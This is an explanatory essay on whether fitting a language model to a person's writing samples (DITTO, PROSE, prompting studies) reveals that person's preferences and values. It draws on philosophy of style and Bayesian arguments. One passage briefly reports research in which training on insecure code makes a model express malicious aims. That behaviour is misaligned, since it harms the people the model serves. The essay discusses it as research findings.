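# Whether imitating a person's writing style reveals their deeper preferences and values

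## What a writing sample gives a learner, and what it is asked to reveal

A large language model learns from vast amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Its default style is generic because developers tune it on ratings from many people. Researchers have developed ways to fit a model to one person's writing, some of which need fewer than ten samples. The aim is usually to produce text the person can use, such as an email draft they can send without rewriting it. Researchers often call the resulting model "aligned" with that person, but in the wider study of AI, alignment means getting a system to act on what people want. It is a separate and harder question whether a model that writes like someone has also learned what that person wants or what matters to them.

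A manager named Dana might give a model four short emails in which she declines meetings. She gives a reason in each and never apologizes. A typical one reads: "I can't join on Thursday. The budget closes that afternoon." Researchers call such samples demonstrations, which are pieces of a person's writing given to a learner as examples of what to produce. The learner here is a model, but a new human assistant reading Dana's outbox would face the same problem.

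### From the wording to the person

A learner could draw conclusions of very different depth from these four emails.

| What the learner infers | For example, about Dana | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Surface features | Two sentences, a reason, no "sorry" | Counting the same features in her other emails |
| How she wants such emails written | She would choose a draft without an apology over one with an apology | Showing her two drafts of her next refusal |
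| What she wants the emails to achieve | She wants to keep the afternoon free without opening a negotiation | Watching what she does when a colleague replies with another time |
| How she ranks competing aims elsewhere | She would put speed ahead of tact when reviewing a junior colleague's report | Giving her a task in which speed and tact conflict |
| Her values | Getting things done matters more to her than harmony | Following her choices across many situations, at work and outside it |

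The emails show only the surface features. The rest are guesses about Dana, each going further beyond the evidence than the one above it. A learner can get the shallow conclusions right without having a view on the deeper ones. To write Dana's fifth refusal, a model has to leave out "sorry" and include a reason, but it doesn't have to know whether she omits apologies because she finds them insincere or because she is in a hurry. The difference starts to matter once the model does more than draft. An assistant that answers invitations on Dana's behalf will at some point have to decide about a meeting requested by a distressed colleague, and four refusals of ordinary meetings don't show what Dana would want in that case.

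Style is how something is written, including its word choice, sentence length, tone and structure. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) adopts the linguists Crystal and Davy's definition of style as "a selection of language habits" that marks out an individual. It contrasts this with Biber and Conrad's narrower usage, which separates style from register (variation due to the situation) and genre (variation due to the format). The distinction matters for Dana because her brevity could be her own or could be how everybody in her office turns down a meeting, and four emails of a single type are not enough to tell which. People also have more than one style, and Dana's refusals show only one of hers. *Consistent yet Contextual* (Yadav, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined how writing varies with audience size, time, preceding context and genre, and found that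 authors are much more recognisable in some settings than in others.

A text's content is its topic, its claims and the opinions it states. Thursday and the budget are content, and the flat wording is style. Some features are harder to classify. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) divides a document into its ideas, meaning what the author decided to say, and its prose, meaning the words that say it. It counts a text's organisation among the ideas, though structure is more commonly considered part of style. Dana's practice of always giving a reason could therefore be content or style, which is awkward because it is also the feature that looks most like a clue to her character.

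The remaining terms describe Dana herself. A preference is her ranking of one outcome or text above another in a given situation. For example, when she declines a routine meeting, she likes the draft without an apology better. A value is a general priority, such as fairness or security, that guides her choices across many situations. If she omits apologies because she cares about candour, she should also be candid when she gives feedback or reports her own mistakes. A habit is behaviour that a familiar situation triggers automatically, whether or not it serves a current goal. Perhaps Dana copied the way an earlier boss wrote refusals and has not thought about it since. The same four emails could come from a preference, a value or a habit.

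### DITTO and its assumption about the writer

The clearest case of learning from so few samples is a training method called DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization). *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, and Shaikh and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. They developed it because conventional fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's internal weights on examples of good output, takes on the order of a thousand samples, and no individual will write a thousand emails to train an assistant.

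DITTO would begin with a short round of conventional fine-tuning on Dana's four emails. The model then writes drafts for each of the four tasks, ten per task in the settings Shaikh and colleagues chose. DITTO ranks Dana's email above all of these drafts, and later drafts above earlier ones, because the model is expected to improve during training. An existing algorithm, direct preference optimisation, trains the model on the ranked pairs by raising the probability of the higher-ranked text and lowering that of the other, relative to the starting model. The model then writes new drafts, which give new pairs, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to rate the drafts, and a few emails can yield as many comparisons as the researchers choose to generate.

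The ranking needs a justification, since nobody asked Dana whether she likes her own email better than the drafts. Shaikh and colleagues supply one by assumption. They posit a reward function r(x, y), a rule that gives each text y for a task x a score, and take it to be the objective of a single individual. They then assume that this individual's samples come from the best possible way of writing by that measure:

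π_E = argmax_π E[r(x, y)]

Here π is a policy, a way of writing that assigns a probability to every possible text for each task. π_E is the policy of the person who supplies the samples, and E is the average over tasks and texts. If no other policy has a higher average score than Dana's, ranking her emails first is legitimate.

The guarantee holds only on average. One of the four emails may be a hurried one that Dana would gladly swap for a model's draft, but DITTO will still rank it first. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge this gap and report that ranking the person's samples first works well in practice. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the trained model scores higher on the person's reward function than the person's own samples do. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the writer already maximises that function, unless the samples happen to fall below her usual standard.

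A more basic limit is that the reward function only scores a text for a given task. It has no term for the outcomes Dana hopes to bring about, such as a free afternoon or a colleague's goodwill. Those outcomes may explain why one text scores higher than another, but the function doesn't represent them. The same is true of the implicit reward, which one can compute by comparing the trained model's probabilities with those of the model it started from. So even if the assumption holds exactly, DITTO learns only how Dana wants such emails written.

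### What DITTO's tests measured

Shaikh and colleagues ran two main tests. The first used existing writing by ten students, who had written emails and blog posts on controversial topics, and ten journalists. For each author, they used DITTO to train a small open model, Mistral 7B, on seven samples. GPT-4 then compared two machine-written texts from different methods with an unseen text by that author, and chose the one the author was more likely to have written. DITTO's output won 77.1% of these comparisons on average (71.7% for the students and 82.5% for the journalists). Conventional fine-tuning on the same samples won 56.8% for the students and 73.9% for the journalists. GPT-4 with the samples in its prompt won 63.9% and 53.7% respectively, and DITTO's lead over it on the student texts was not statistically significant.

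This measures resemblance only relative to other machine-written texts. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, later compared DITTO's output with the students' and journalists' own writing, using the same two collections and GPT-4o as judge. A perfect imitation would win half the time. DITTO's won 25% of the time for the students and 10% for the journalists. Cho and colleagues reached 54.5% for the students and 57% for the journalists without any fine-tuning, by filling the prompt of a larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with its own failed attempts and explanations of what was wrong with them. They suspected that Claude might already have seen the news articles during training, which makes the student figure more informative.

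It is also unclear what GPT-4 rewards in such comparisons. Shaikh and colleagues checked it by asking it to tell an author's text from another text on the same topic. It was right 82% of the time when the other text was by another person, and 99% of the time when it was by unpersonalised GPT-4. So GPT-4 is much better at spotting generic machine prose than at telling two people apart, and a method could win many comparisons by sounding less like a chatbot without sounding much like the author. A control model trained on somebody else's samples would have separated the two effects, but neither of DITTO's tests included one.

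For the second test, Shaikh and colleagues recruited 16 participants on Twitter, many of them doctoral students. Each picked four email tasks and wrote two demonstrations for each of two tasks, with a GPT-4 draft on screen to edit or ignore. For the other two tasks, participants chose the email they preferred from each pair, without knowing which method had produced which. On the whole, they got emails they preferred more often by showing what they wanted than by describing it. Across 320 choices, DITTO had a win rate of 68.8%, compared with 55.5% for conventional fine-tuning, 51.6% for GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt, 46.9% for GPT-4 with instructions that participants wrote and refined themselves, and 27.3% for GPT-4 with no personal information.

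That result goes one step further than the first, from how a person writes to how the person wants an email written, but the test tasks were similar to the demonstrations. One participant supplied an email to a friend about a film, and the test was an email to a friend about a recipe. When generating task suggestions, the researchers asked for tasks that would lead to writing with "the same style or values", so the design excluded cases in which a participant's aims might diverge. Shaikh and colleagues describe preferences shown through demonstrations as often specific to one domain. Many of the demonstrations were also GPT-4 drafts that participants had edited, keeping roughly half of the wording. Leaving a sentence unchanged is weaker evidence of what a participant wants than writing it.

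Neither test measured values. No participant had to choose between two things that both mattered to them, and nobody compared the trained models with an independent account of what the writers cared about. A model could have achieved the same scores without representing the aims behind the emails.

Increasing the number of student samples from one to three improved DITTO's win rate by about 12%, and using seven brought the total gain to about 15%. Training on one researcher's ratings of 500 pairs of outputs from the untuned model did not match DITTO's performance with four demonstrations. A few samples carry a lot of information about how someone wants a certain kind of text to sound. The leveling off by the seventh sample means only that more samples of the same sort add little resemblance.

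### How well newer models imitate ordinary writers

DITTO's experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024. Later work has mostly tested a simpler method, in which researchers put a few writing samples into a stronger model's prompt and ask for a new text in the same style. Outside formal genres, this works poorly for ordinary people, unlike famous authors whose books are in the model's training data.

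*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, could imitate the writing of 400 people. For each person, the models received five writing samples and a neutral summary of the text they had to write. A classifier trained to decide whether two texts have the same author then compared each imitation with the person's real text. It attributed both texts to the same author for about 96% of the emails and a similar share of the news articles, but only 50–66% of the forum posts and about a fifth of the blog posts. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference.

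The email figure overstates how well the models imitated style. The verification model still accepted 85% of the emails when the models were given only the summary and no samples, so much of the match came from shared content. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, controlled for content by having GPT-4o rewrite one fixed text by a different person in the style of each target. They did this for emails, text messages and tweets, and six established verification methods generally rejected the results. Both this study and that of Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on emails from the archive of the Enron corporation. Their results were opposite most likely because they handled content differently, although their classifiers differed too. The samples did have some effect in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, where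 adding them raised from 28% to 60% the share of imitated emails for which a second classifier placed the true author among its five best guesses.

The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of content. In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) had Qwen 3, a mid-sized open model, imitate 50 bloggers and scored the results with a neural network that places texts by the same author close together. Two texts by the same blogger scored 0.76 on average and texts by two different bloggers 0.63, while the imitations scored about 0.5 against their targets. The output did change with the target, but it was less similar to any human's writing than two random humans' writing is to each other. An AI judge also checked the same texts for the author's characteristic traits. Its scores had practically no correlation with the authorship scores (r = 0.01), and it rated one group of imitations above the bloggers'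 own writing. The GPT-4 judge that Shaikh and colleagues used was better validated, but their 77% would still be easier to interpret alongside an authorship measure.

In the newest test, *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) used six models available in January 2026, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. For each of 100 Amazon customers, they gave each model three of the customer's product reviews and asked for a review in a category those samples did not cover. They chose the 100 customers with the most consistent style out of 2,144, which should have made the task easier. Gemini 3 Pro's reviews passed as the customer's own 32.5% of the time, Claude's 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast's 1.5%. The other three models' reviews never passed.

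Gemini achieved this resemblance largely by copying. Its reviews repeated around 700 sentences word for word from the samples, while the customers' own reviews shared 58 with each other. Telling it not to copy barely reduced the number. A model imitating Dana could likewise paste "The budget closes that afternoon" into the next refusal it writes. It would score well on resemblance without learning anything about her, and the reason it gave might well be false.

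Gupta and Ishihara found that five of the six models imitated a customer more closely when the customer's samples were more uniform. Uniform subject matter seems to have the opposite effect. When Wang and colleagues picked five samples on the same topic as the target text instead of five at random, the second classifier's success on emails fell from 69% to 36%, probably because a narrow set shows less of the person's range. Dana's four refusals are alike in style, but they have the same fault because they are all about declining meetings.

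These prompting studies do not show what a method like DITTO would achieve on a current model, since DITTO changes the model's weights and they did not. Stronger models have also come out since January 2026, and they are very good at recognizing the style of writers they already know. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 single Reddit comments with no list of candidates and no web access, and it named the account behind 69% of those by very active users. This is recognition rather than imitation, and it depends on familiarity. Claude Opus 5.5 could not identify who wrote any of 91 stories by authors it did not know. Dana's emails have never been public, so a model can draw conclusions about her only from the four emails and from what it already assumes about people who write that way.

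## The view that style expresses a person's values

In four emails, Dana gave her reason for missing the meeting and did not apologise. On one view, consistent choices like these come from a value that also guides her when she isn't writing, such as a respect for plain dealing. If so, a reader could infer part of what matters to her from those choices. Philosophers of art have defended this view for novelists and painters. A version of it also concerns language models, which are trained on the work of far more authors than any person could read and so have more evidence for guessing what sort of person writes in a given way.

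### Robinson on style and character

In an influential paper, "Style and Personality in the Literary Work" (1985), the philosopher Jenefer Robinson argued that style is a way of doing things. A novelist describes a room or introduces a character in a certain way, much as people dress or make decisions in a certain way, and how they do it expresses what they are like. Robinson was rejecting the idea that a style is a collection of verbal features, such as long sentences, abstract words or frequent negatives. Baron and Harberd, a literary scholar and a philosopher who discussed her paper on the University College London podcast *Selfy Stories*, describe her objection that a list of features can't explain why frequent negatives can be central to one author's style but incidental in another's work.

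Robinson uses "expresses" in a causal sense. In *Personal Style and Artistic Style*, the philosopher Nick Riggle (2015) quotes her as holding that an inner quality of mind or character causes behaviour and leaves its "trace" on it. These qualities include attitudes, interests and "moral qualities", so her view is close to one about values. They must also be lasting, so a curt email that Dana wrote in a passing bad mood wouldn't count. This is one reason for a learner to want several samples.

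In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artistic style* (1998), Robinson adds that a recurring feature belongs to an artist's style only if it helps to express the artist's character. A painter's signature, for example, recurs on every canvas but usually isn't part of the style. This sense of "style" is narrower than how something is written, and it makes the link between style and character true by definition. But Dana's emails may have a dozen recurring features, including a sign-off that her email program adds, and a learner has to work out which of them express her character before it can learn anything about her from them. DITTO doesn't attempt this, and raises the probability of the whole email, including the sign-off.

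Robinson herself raised the best-known objection to her view. She described Tolstoy's personality as "querulous and intolerant", yet he treats the characters in *Anna Karenina* with compassion and understanding. She responded that style expresses the personality the author appears to have, judging by the work, whether or not the author actually had it. Riggle thinks this abandons too much of her original aim, which was to find what in an artist's mind makes the work the way it is, because a merely apparent personality can't cause anything. Baron similarly objects that an author who exists only on the page is a product of the style, so the style can't express them. Harberd considers this largely a dispute about words, because philosophers also say that music expresses sadness when no musician is sad. But the change matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to learn about the real Dana, because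 the personality her emails suggest could be quite unlike her own.

### Riggle on ideals

Riggle answers the Tolstoy problem by arguing that style expresses a person's ideals, meaning the kind of person they aspire to be. He reaches this view through two counterexamples to the idea that style expresses personality. A driver who loses her temper in the slightest traffic is expressing her personality, but nobody would admire her for her style. And someone with a nervous, abrasive personality can have a calm and charming style, because calm and charm are what that person aims at. Artists also have ideals for their art, so Tolstoy may have aspired to compassion as a novelist while showing little of it at home.

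This is the most promising form of the view for a learner interested in values, because an ideal is much closer to a value than a personality trait is. Hopkins and Riggle (2021) explain in *Artistic Style as the Expression of Ideals* that an ideal ranks some ways of being above others and sets a standard that the person can fail to meet. A cheerful man who is gloomy for a day hasn't failed at anything. But if Dana's flat refusals express an ideal of straightforwardness, she should be dissatisfied with an email that she padded with excuses, and she should want to fix it. The learner could check the inference by showing her such an email and asking what she thinks of it. If she merely tends to be brief, she may not mind the padding.

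Ideals would also explain why separate features of a style go together. Riggle borrows an idea from the philosopher Richard Wollheim, who argued that a painter works by rules and needs a higher rule to coordinate them. A painter might avoid outlines, keep to earth tones and light the whole canvas evenly, all because the canvas should be simple and clean. Dana's brevity, her habit of giving reasons and her lack of apologies could likewise follow from one ideal of treating colleagues as busy adults. Unlike a learner that knew only these three features, one that identified the ideal could predict things it had never seen her do, such as how she opens an email with bad news.

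Hopkins and Riggle distinguish three senses of "expression". In the forensic sense, someone who examines the work can discover the ideals that shaped it. In the communicative sense, the artist also intends the audience to discover them. In the third sense, articulation, making the work shows the artist what her ideals are. The forensic sense is enough for a model reading Dana's outbox, so it doesn't matter that she never meant her emails as a statement about herself. All three senses require that the ideal helped cause the text, so a reader could not discover Dana's ideals from refusals she merely copied from an earlier boss.

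Riggle's view also supports only limited inferences from a person's style to their values. He points out that two businessmen can wear the same grey suit while only one of them is expressing his ideals, so an observer can't tell from the look alone which man has style. A person's ideals can also conflict with their other concerns. A father may value being a father and still aspire to the life of a cosmopolitan bachelor. And an artist's ideals for art need not apply to anything else. Critics who knew Édouard Manet's unconventional paintings were surprised when an 1867 portrait showed him dressed like a bourgeois gentleman. Applied to Dana, the view makes it reasonable to infer what she aspires to when she writes refusals, but it leaves open whether she aspires to the same thing when she reviews a junior colleague's report.

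### The author a text implies

Literary critics call the person a reader infers from a text the implied author. Wayne Booth used the term in *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1983, first published in 1961) and described this figure as "the sum of his own choices". He thought that no author can be neutral towards all values and that style is one of the main sources of insight into an author's norms. But he warned against treating the implied author as the real one. Different works by one writer imply different people, and so do a person's ordinary letters, which vary with the correspondent and the purpose.

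Booth's main example is the novelist Henry Fielding. A reader who had only *Jonathan Wild* would picture a man absorbed in public affairs and the damage done by ambition. *Joseph Andrews* and *Tom Jones* suggest somebody much more light-hearted, and the author implied by *Amelia* is solemn and sententious. A reader could compare the books and keep what they share, which is roughly what a learner would do with varied samples of Dana's writing. Booth finds that the Fielding implied by each book values benevolence and generosity and deplores selfish brutality, but that the same is true of the author implied by most significant works before the twentieth century. These shared values may therefore be Fielding's own without setting him apart from anybody else. Similarly, a learner could easily conclude, correctly, from a wide range of Dana's writing that she values honesty and consideration, but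 still know nothing about her that it couldn't have guessed beforehand.

One reply to Booth's warning is that critics have misunderstood who the implied author is. Shen (2013), in *Implied Author, Authorial Audience, and Context*, argues that Booth meant the real person in the role they take on while writing, not a separate being between the writer and the page. The "real author", in this account, is the same person in daily life. Booth later gave the example of Robert Frost, who worked hard, perhaps for days, on the rhythms and line lengths of "A Time to Talk" but was, in the first unflattering biography, "an appalling man, petty, vindictive". On Shen's reading, both are the real Frost, who chose every word of the poem in his role as its writer.

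That reply answers the worry that a reader only ever meets a fiction. If Shen is right, the priorities that guided Dana's writing were really hers, at least while she wrote. Booth even allows that a novelist may have been sincere only while writing the novel, in which case the text would be better evidence than the novelist's life. But Shen separates the person writing one text from the same person writing another as firmly as she separates either from the person in daily life. Her defence therefore makes the inference safer by limiting it to the occasion on which the text was written, whereas a value, by definition, guides choices across many occasions.

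### What sort of person would write this?

Training encourages a language model to attempt the same task as Booth's reader. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on the research blog of Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes how this could work. In the first phase of training, a model has to predict text, such as the next post in a forum discussion. It helps to represent the participants' goals and personalities as well as their writing styles. In one example, a story has Linda ask her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. An early-stage Claude model continued it by having David write a lukewarm reference, which required keeping track of what David wanted and what Linda didn't know. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way personas.

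The idea is older than its name, and Marks and colleagues credit several predecessors. One is the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, who argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a model can infer properties of whoever probably produced a text, such as their beliefs and goals, and use them to predict what comes next. Although training documents don't record what their writers were thinking, a model can learn which ways of writing tend to go with which stated opinions, complaints and decisions, because the same person's writing often contains all of these.

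Marks and colleagues apply the idea to the later phase of training, in which developers turn the predictor into an assistant. They propose that when a model is trained to give response y to input x, it in effect infers what sort of character would say y in response to x, and training then makes the assistant more like that character. They use this to explain why training on a narrow behaviour can change how a model behaves elsewhere. For instance, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the nineteenth century. Someone who uses the old names is more likely to be living at that time. In this example, the model generalised from word choice to the writer's circumstances, and values were not involved.

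The traits we can infer from writing depend on its context. Training a model to write insecure code can make it express malicious aims, but the effect disappears if the training prompts ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that code written on request is evidence of obedience, not malice. Similarly, if Dana's company had told all managers to stop apologising in emails, her refusals to apologise would be evidence that she follows company policy, and a model without access to the policy would infer a trait she may not have.

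On this account, training a model on Dana's emails should shorten its sentences and also move it towards the sort of character who writes such emails, including other traits the training text associates with that character, perhaps impatience, seniority or a dislike of fuss. Marks and colleagues are writing about the assistant's character, though, not about recovering a particular user's values, and they say they are unsure how complete their account is. It would explain why a model draws conclusions about Dana's values, but whether those conclusions are correct depends on whether she resembles other people who write as she does. If most terse writers in the training text are impatient, the model will portray her as impatient, even if she is terse because she thinks long emails waste her colleagues' time.

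### How weak clues add up

The best argument for learning values from a handful of samples is that no single sample has to reveal much. Suppose a learner is deciding between two accounts of Dana. On one, getting things done matters more to her than harmony. On the other, harmony comes first. Suppose also that a person with the first priority would write a refusal like hers 60% of the time, and a person with the second 30% of the time. Each such email is then twice as likely under the first account as under the second. By Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies its odds by that ratio once for every email:

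odds after n emails = prior odds × 2^n

The prior odds are the learner's odds before it has seen any of Dana's writing. If they are even, her four emails bring the odds to 16 to 1 in favour of the first account. Seven emails, as many samples as DITTO had from each author in its first test, would bring them to 128 to 1, a probability of more than 99%. If the prior odds were 20 to 1 against the first account, seven emails would still bring them to about 6 to 1 in its favour. If the prior odds were even but one of the seven emails contained an apology, the final odds would still be about 37 to 1.

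The argument is useful in practice because a model has read how millions of people turn down requests, so it is better placed to estimate the 60% and the 30% than a new assistant who has known a few dozen colleagues. But the result depends heavily on the ratio between the two figures.

| How much likelier each email is under the first account | Odds after four emails | Odds after seven emails |
|---|---|---|
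| 2 times | 16 to 1 | 128 to 1 |
| 1.5 times | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| 1.1 times | 1.5 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| Equally likely | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

If the ratio is 1.1, seven emails change the learner's estimate only slightly. The true ratio for refusals like Dana's is unknown, and finding it would require measuring how people's texts relate to their values.

The multiplication also assumes that the emails are independent under each account, meaning that one email doesn't help predict the next. This is rarely true of emails by one person. Once Dana has refused three meetings without an apology, a fourth refusal without one is likely whatever she values, because people repeat themselves. The learner should therefore ask how likely the fourth email is under each account *given the first three*, and the two answers may be almost the same. If Dana pastes every refusal from one template, seven emails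 provide no more information than one, and the odds stay at 2 to 1. A refusal, a progress report and a letter of condolence would be closer to independent than three refusals. The calculation also compares only the two accounts the learner started with, so it leaves out any third explanation.

### PROSE and its simulated users

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) presents PROSE (Preference Reasoning by Observing and Synthesizing Examples), a method that uses a model to infer a person's preferences from their writing. The prompt tells the model that underlying preferences account for how the user writes. PROSE produces a written description of these preferences that the person can read and correct, whereas DITTO changes a model's weights.

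PROSE first has the model write its own version of one of Dana's emails, using any preferences it has already inferred from her earlier emails. The model compares its version with hers, revises its description of her preferences to account for the differences, and tries again, for up to five rounds. It then splits the description into separate preferences, such as "don't apologise" and "give one reason", and rates how strongly Dana's other relevant emails confirm or contradict each one. PROSE discards those with low average ratings, which removes preferences that fit only one email.

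To test PROSE, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues built PLUME (Preference Learning from User Emails and Memos), a benchmark with four simulated email writers and five simulated writers of article summaries. They gave each writer four preferences and instructed GPT-4o to "heavily emphasize" them in the text it wrote. One email writer had to be blatantly sarcastic, include hyperboles, use an informal tone and write in the third person. One summary writer had to use a step-by-step structure, a simile, ampersands in place of "and", and the style of a children's book. PROSE received five samples from each writer. GPT-4o then rated how similar the inferred description was to the true list of preferences, from 0 to 4, and how well new text written from that description followed the list, from −2 to 2.

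| Method, averaged over four models | Similarity of inferred to true preferences (0 to 4) | How well new text followed the true preferences (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | – | −1.00 |
| CIPHER, an earlier method that infers a description in one step | 1.44 | 0.14 |
| PROSE | 1.49 | 1.07 |
| Samples in the prompt, no description | – | 1.37 |
| PROSE plus samples in the prompt | 1.37 | 1.49 |
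| The true list itself | 3.87 | 1.83 |

PROSE produced far better text than CIPHER, by a third of the difference between having no information about the user and having the true list of preferences. But its descriptions of those preferences were hardly more accurate than CIPHER's. PROSE's score of 1.49 is between "slightly similar" and "moderately similar", and even with GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, it reached only about 1.9. Putting the writing samples in the prompt without inferring any preferences produced better text on average than using PROSE's descriptions, although PROSE was slightly ahead with GPT-4o. So even for users whose writing did come from preferences, a model could write much more like them without describing those preferences much more accurately.

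Some of the errors went beyond style. The preferences listed for one simulated user were a third-person narrative, rhetorical questions, words in capitals and the style of a tweet. In all five rounds, PROSE's description of this user also included "focus on emotional impact". Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues attribute similar mistakes to the content of the chat forum posts that the users were summarising. The model had mistaken a feature of the posts for a preference of the person summarising them. With a real user, this mistake could easily pass for an insight into what the person cares about.

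The larger problem with the test is that it is circular. Every simulated user wrote from a list of preferences, so there was always a preference to recover, and the statement in PROSE's prompt was true by construction. The benchmark can therefore measure how well PROSE finds preferences that exist, but not how often it would report a preference where there is none, or whether real people's writing comes from preferences in the first place. Most of the items on the lists are also surface features. A few, such as being "sharply critical", are closer to attitudes, but none is a priority that would guide somebody's choices outside writing. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues kept the items on each list as unrelated as possible. That makes scoring cleaner, but it also means that no single ideal ties a user's features together, and on Riggle's view a learner should look for such an ideal.

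A small study with real people doesn't remove the circularity. Sixteen participants compared texts produced by different methods. PROSE combined with samples won 69.4% of comparisons against samples alone and 91.8% against CIPHER. But the texts were written for four of the simulated users' preference lists, and the participants contributed no writing or preferences of their own. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues say that a full-scale human trial is still needed.

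A more demanding benchmark would include simulated users whose style came from something other than their preferences, such as a deadline or a company template, and count how often PROSE inferred preferences from it anyway. PROSE's consistency check would probably not prevent this error, because it keeps whatever recurs across a person's samples, and a template's wording appears in all of them.

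## The view that the same text fits many different intentions

A company template is only one possible reason Dana's four refusals are alike. She might keep them short out of respect for her colleagues' time, or to protect her own. She might have copied the wording from an earlier boss, or type all her refusals on a phone between meetings. Any of these would produce the four emails the learner has. This is a case of underdetermination, in which several incompatible explanations fit the same evidence equally well.

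Someone who holds this view can accept that Dana's values shape her writing, but inferring those values from the writing is difficult. If several sets of aims lead to the same text, a learner can't tell from the text which set she has. If it picks one, it is relying on what it assumed before it read her emails.

### Where the explanations come apart

The four explanations agree about Dana's next refusal of an ordinary meeting, but they disagree about other things she might do.

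| Why the refusals are short and flat | Ten minutes with Dana would save a colleague a day's work | Dana calls a meeting herself | Dana refuses a meeting from her office computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She respects her colleagues' time | She agrees | She invites few people and keeps it brief | The email is as short as before |
| She guards her own time | She refuses | She picks the hour that suits her and invites anyone who might be useful | The email is as short as before |
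| She copied a template | No prediction | No prediction | The wording is the same as before |
| She types on a phone | No prediction | No prediction | The email is longer and may contain an apology |

Dana would have written the same emails whether she wanted to respect her colleagues' time or protect her own. An assistant that learned from those emails and manages her calendar will get the request for ten minutes wrong if it confuses the two motives.

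The two blank-looking rows pose a separate problem. If Dana copied a template or was typing on a phone, her emails contain almost no information about how she ranks her time against other people's, but a learner that assumes her style reflects some aim will still infer one.

### Why more emails may not help

In the favourable version of the odds calculation, four emails raised even odds to 16 to 1 because each was twice as likely under one account of Dana as under the other. But if Dana would write a short refusal 60% of the time whether she was respecting her colleagues' time or guarding her own, each email multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.6, which is 1. A learner that starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the selfish explanation will still assign it those odds after a thousand such refusals.

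Those thousand refusals would still be strong evidence against the idea that Dana likes long, chatty emails, and they would make the learner very good at predicting her next refusal. The failure is easy to miss because the learner's accuracy keeps improving while the odds between the remaining explanations don't change.

The calculation also fails when the samples share a cause. As before, a manager who puts results first leaves out the apology 60% of the time, and one who puts harmony first does so 30% of the time. Suppose each manager reuses the form of her previous refusal half the time. After a refusal with no apology, the next one also has none with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 for the results-first manager and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 for the other. The first email without an apology still doubles the odds that the manager puts results first, but each later one multiplies them by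 only 0.80/0.65, or about 1.23.

| How often she reuses the form of her last refusal | Odds after four emails | Odds after seven emails |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 16 to 1 | 128 to 1 |
| Half the time | 3.7 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| Nine times in ten | 2.2 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Always | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

The emails don't show which row applies, because a manager who reuses her wording and one who makes the same decision afresh each time would both be expected to send identical refusals. If the learner assumes she never reuses anything when she nearly always does, it will assign a probability of more than 99% to a conclusion that deserves about 70%.

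A writing sample from a different setting can help distinguish between two explanations for Dana's brevity, which more refusals typed on her phone cannot do. Suppose an email from her office computer would be short 60% of the time if she is brief out of respect for her colleagues' time, and 20% of the time if she is brief because she types on a phone. One short email from the office computer would then triple the odds that the explanation is respect rather than the phone.

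### What the implicit reward leaves open

DITTO trains a model rather than listing explanations and weighing them, and we can then compute an implicit reward from the model's probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived this reward when it introduced the training algorithm that DITTO uses. We can use the derivation to work out exactly what Dana's emails establish.

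It begins with a goal for training. The model should write texts that earn a high reward r(x, y), but it pays a penalty for moving away from the starting model π_ref:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y) − α log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

The number α sets the strength of the penalty. For each task x, the best policy under this goal is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x)

The best policy keeps the starting model's probabilities but shifts them towards texts with a high reward. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/α) over all possible texts, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

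r(x, y) = α log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + α log Z(x)

Shaikh and colleagues print the last term with a minus sign in their paper on DITTO, but the plus sign is correct. A case with only two possible drafts confirms it. Suppose α is 1 and the starting model writes the draft without an apology 20% of the time and the draft with one 80% of the time. If their rewards are 4.39 and 1.61 respectively, Z(x) is about 20.1, and its natural logarithm is about 3. The best policy then writes the draft without an apology 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time. The logarithms of the two probability ratios are 1.39 and −1.39. Adding 3 to each returns the rewards, whereas subtracting 3 gives −1.61 and −4.39. The error doesn't affect DITTO's training, which only compares pairs of texts for the same task, so the term cancels.

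For the same reason, we can't learn the size of that term from the comparisons. Rewards of 1.39 and −1.39 would have led to the same trained model as 4.39 and 1.61, and so would 101.39 and 98.61. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the task, and they prove that equivalent functions have the same best policy. Shaikh and colleagues describe the link between policies and reward functions as one-to-one, but that is true only if each family of equivalent functions counts as one.

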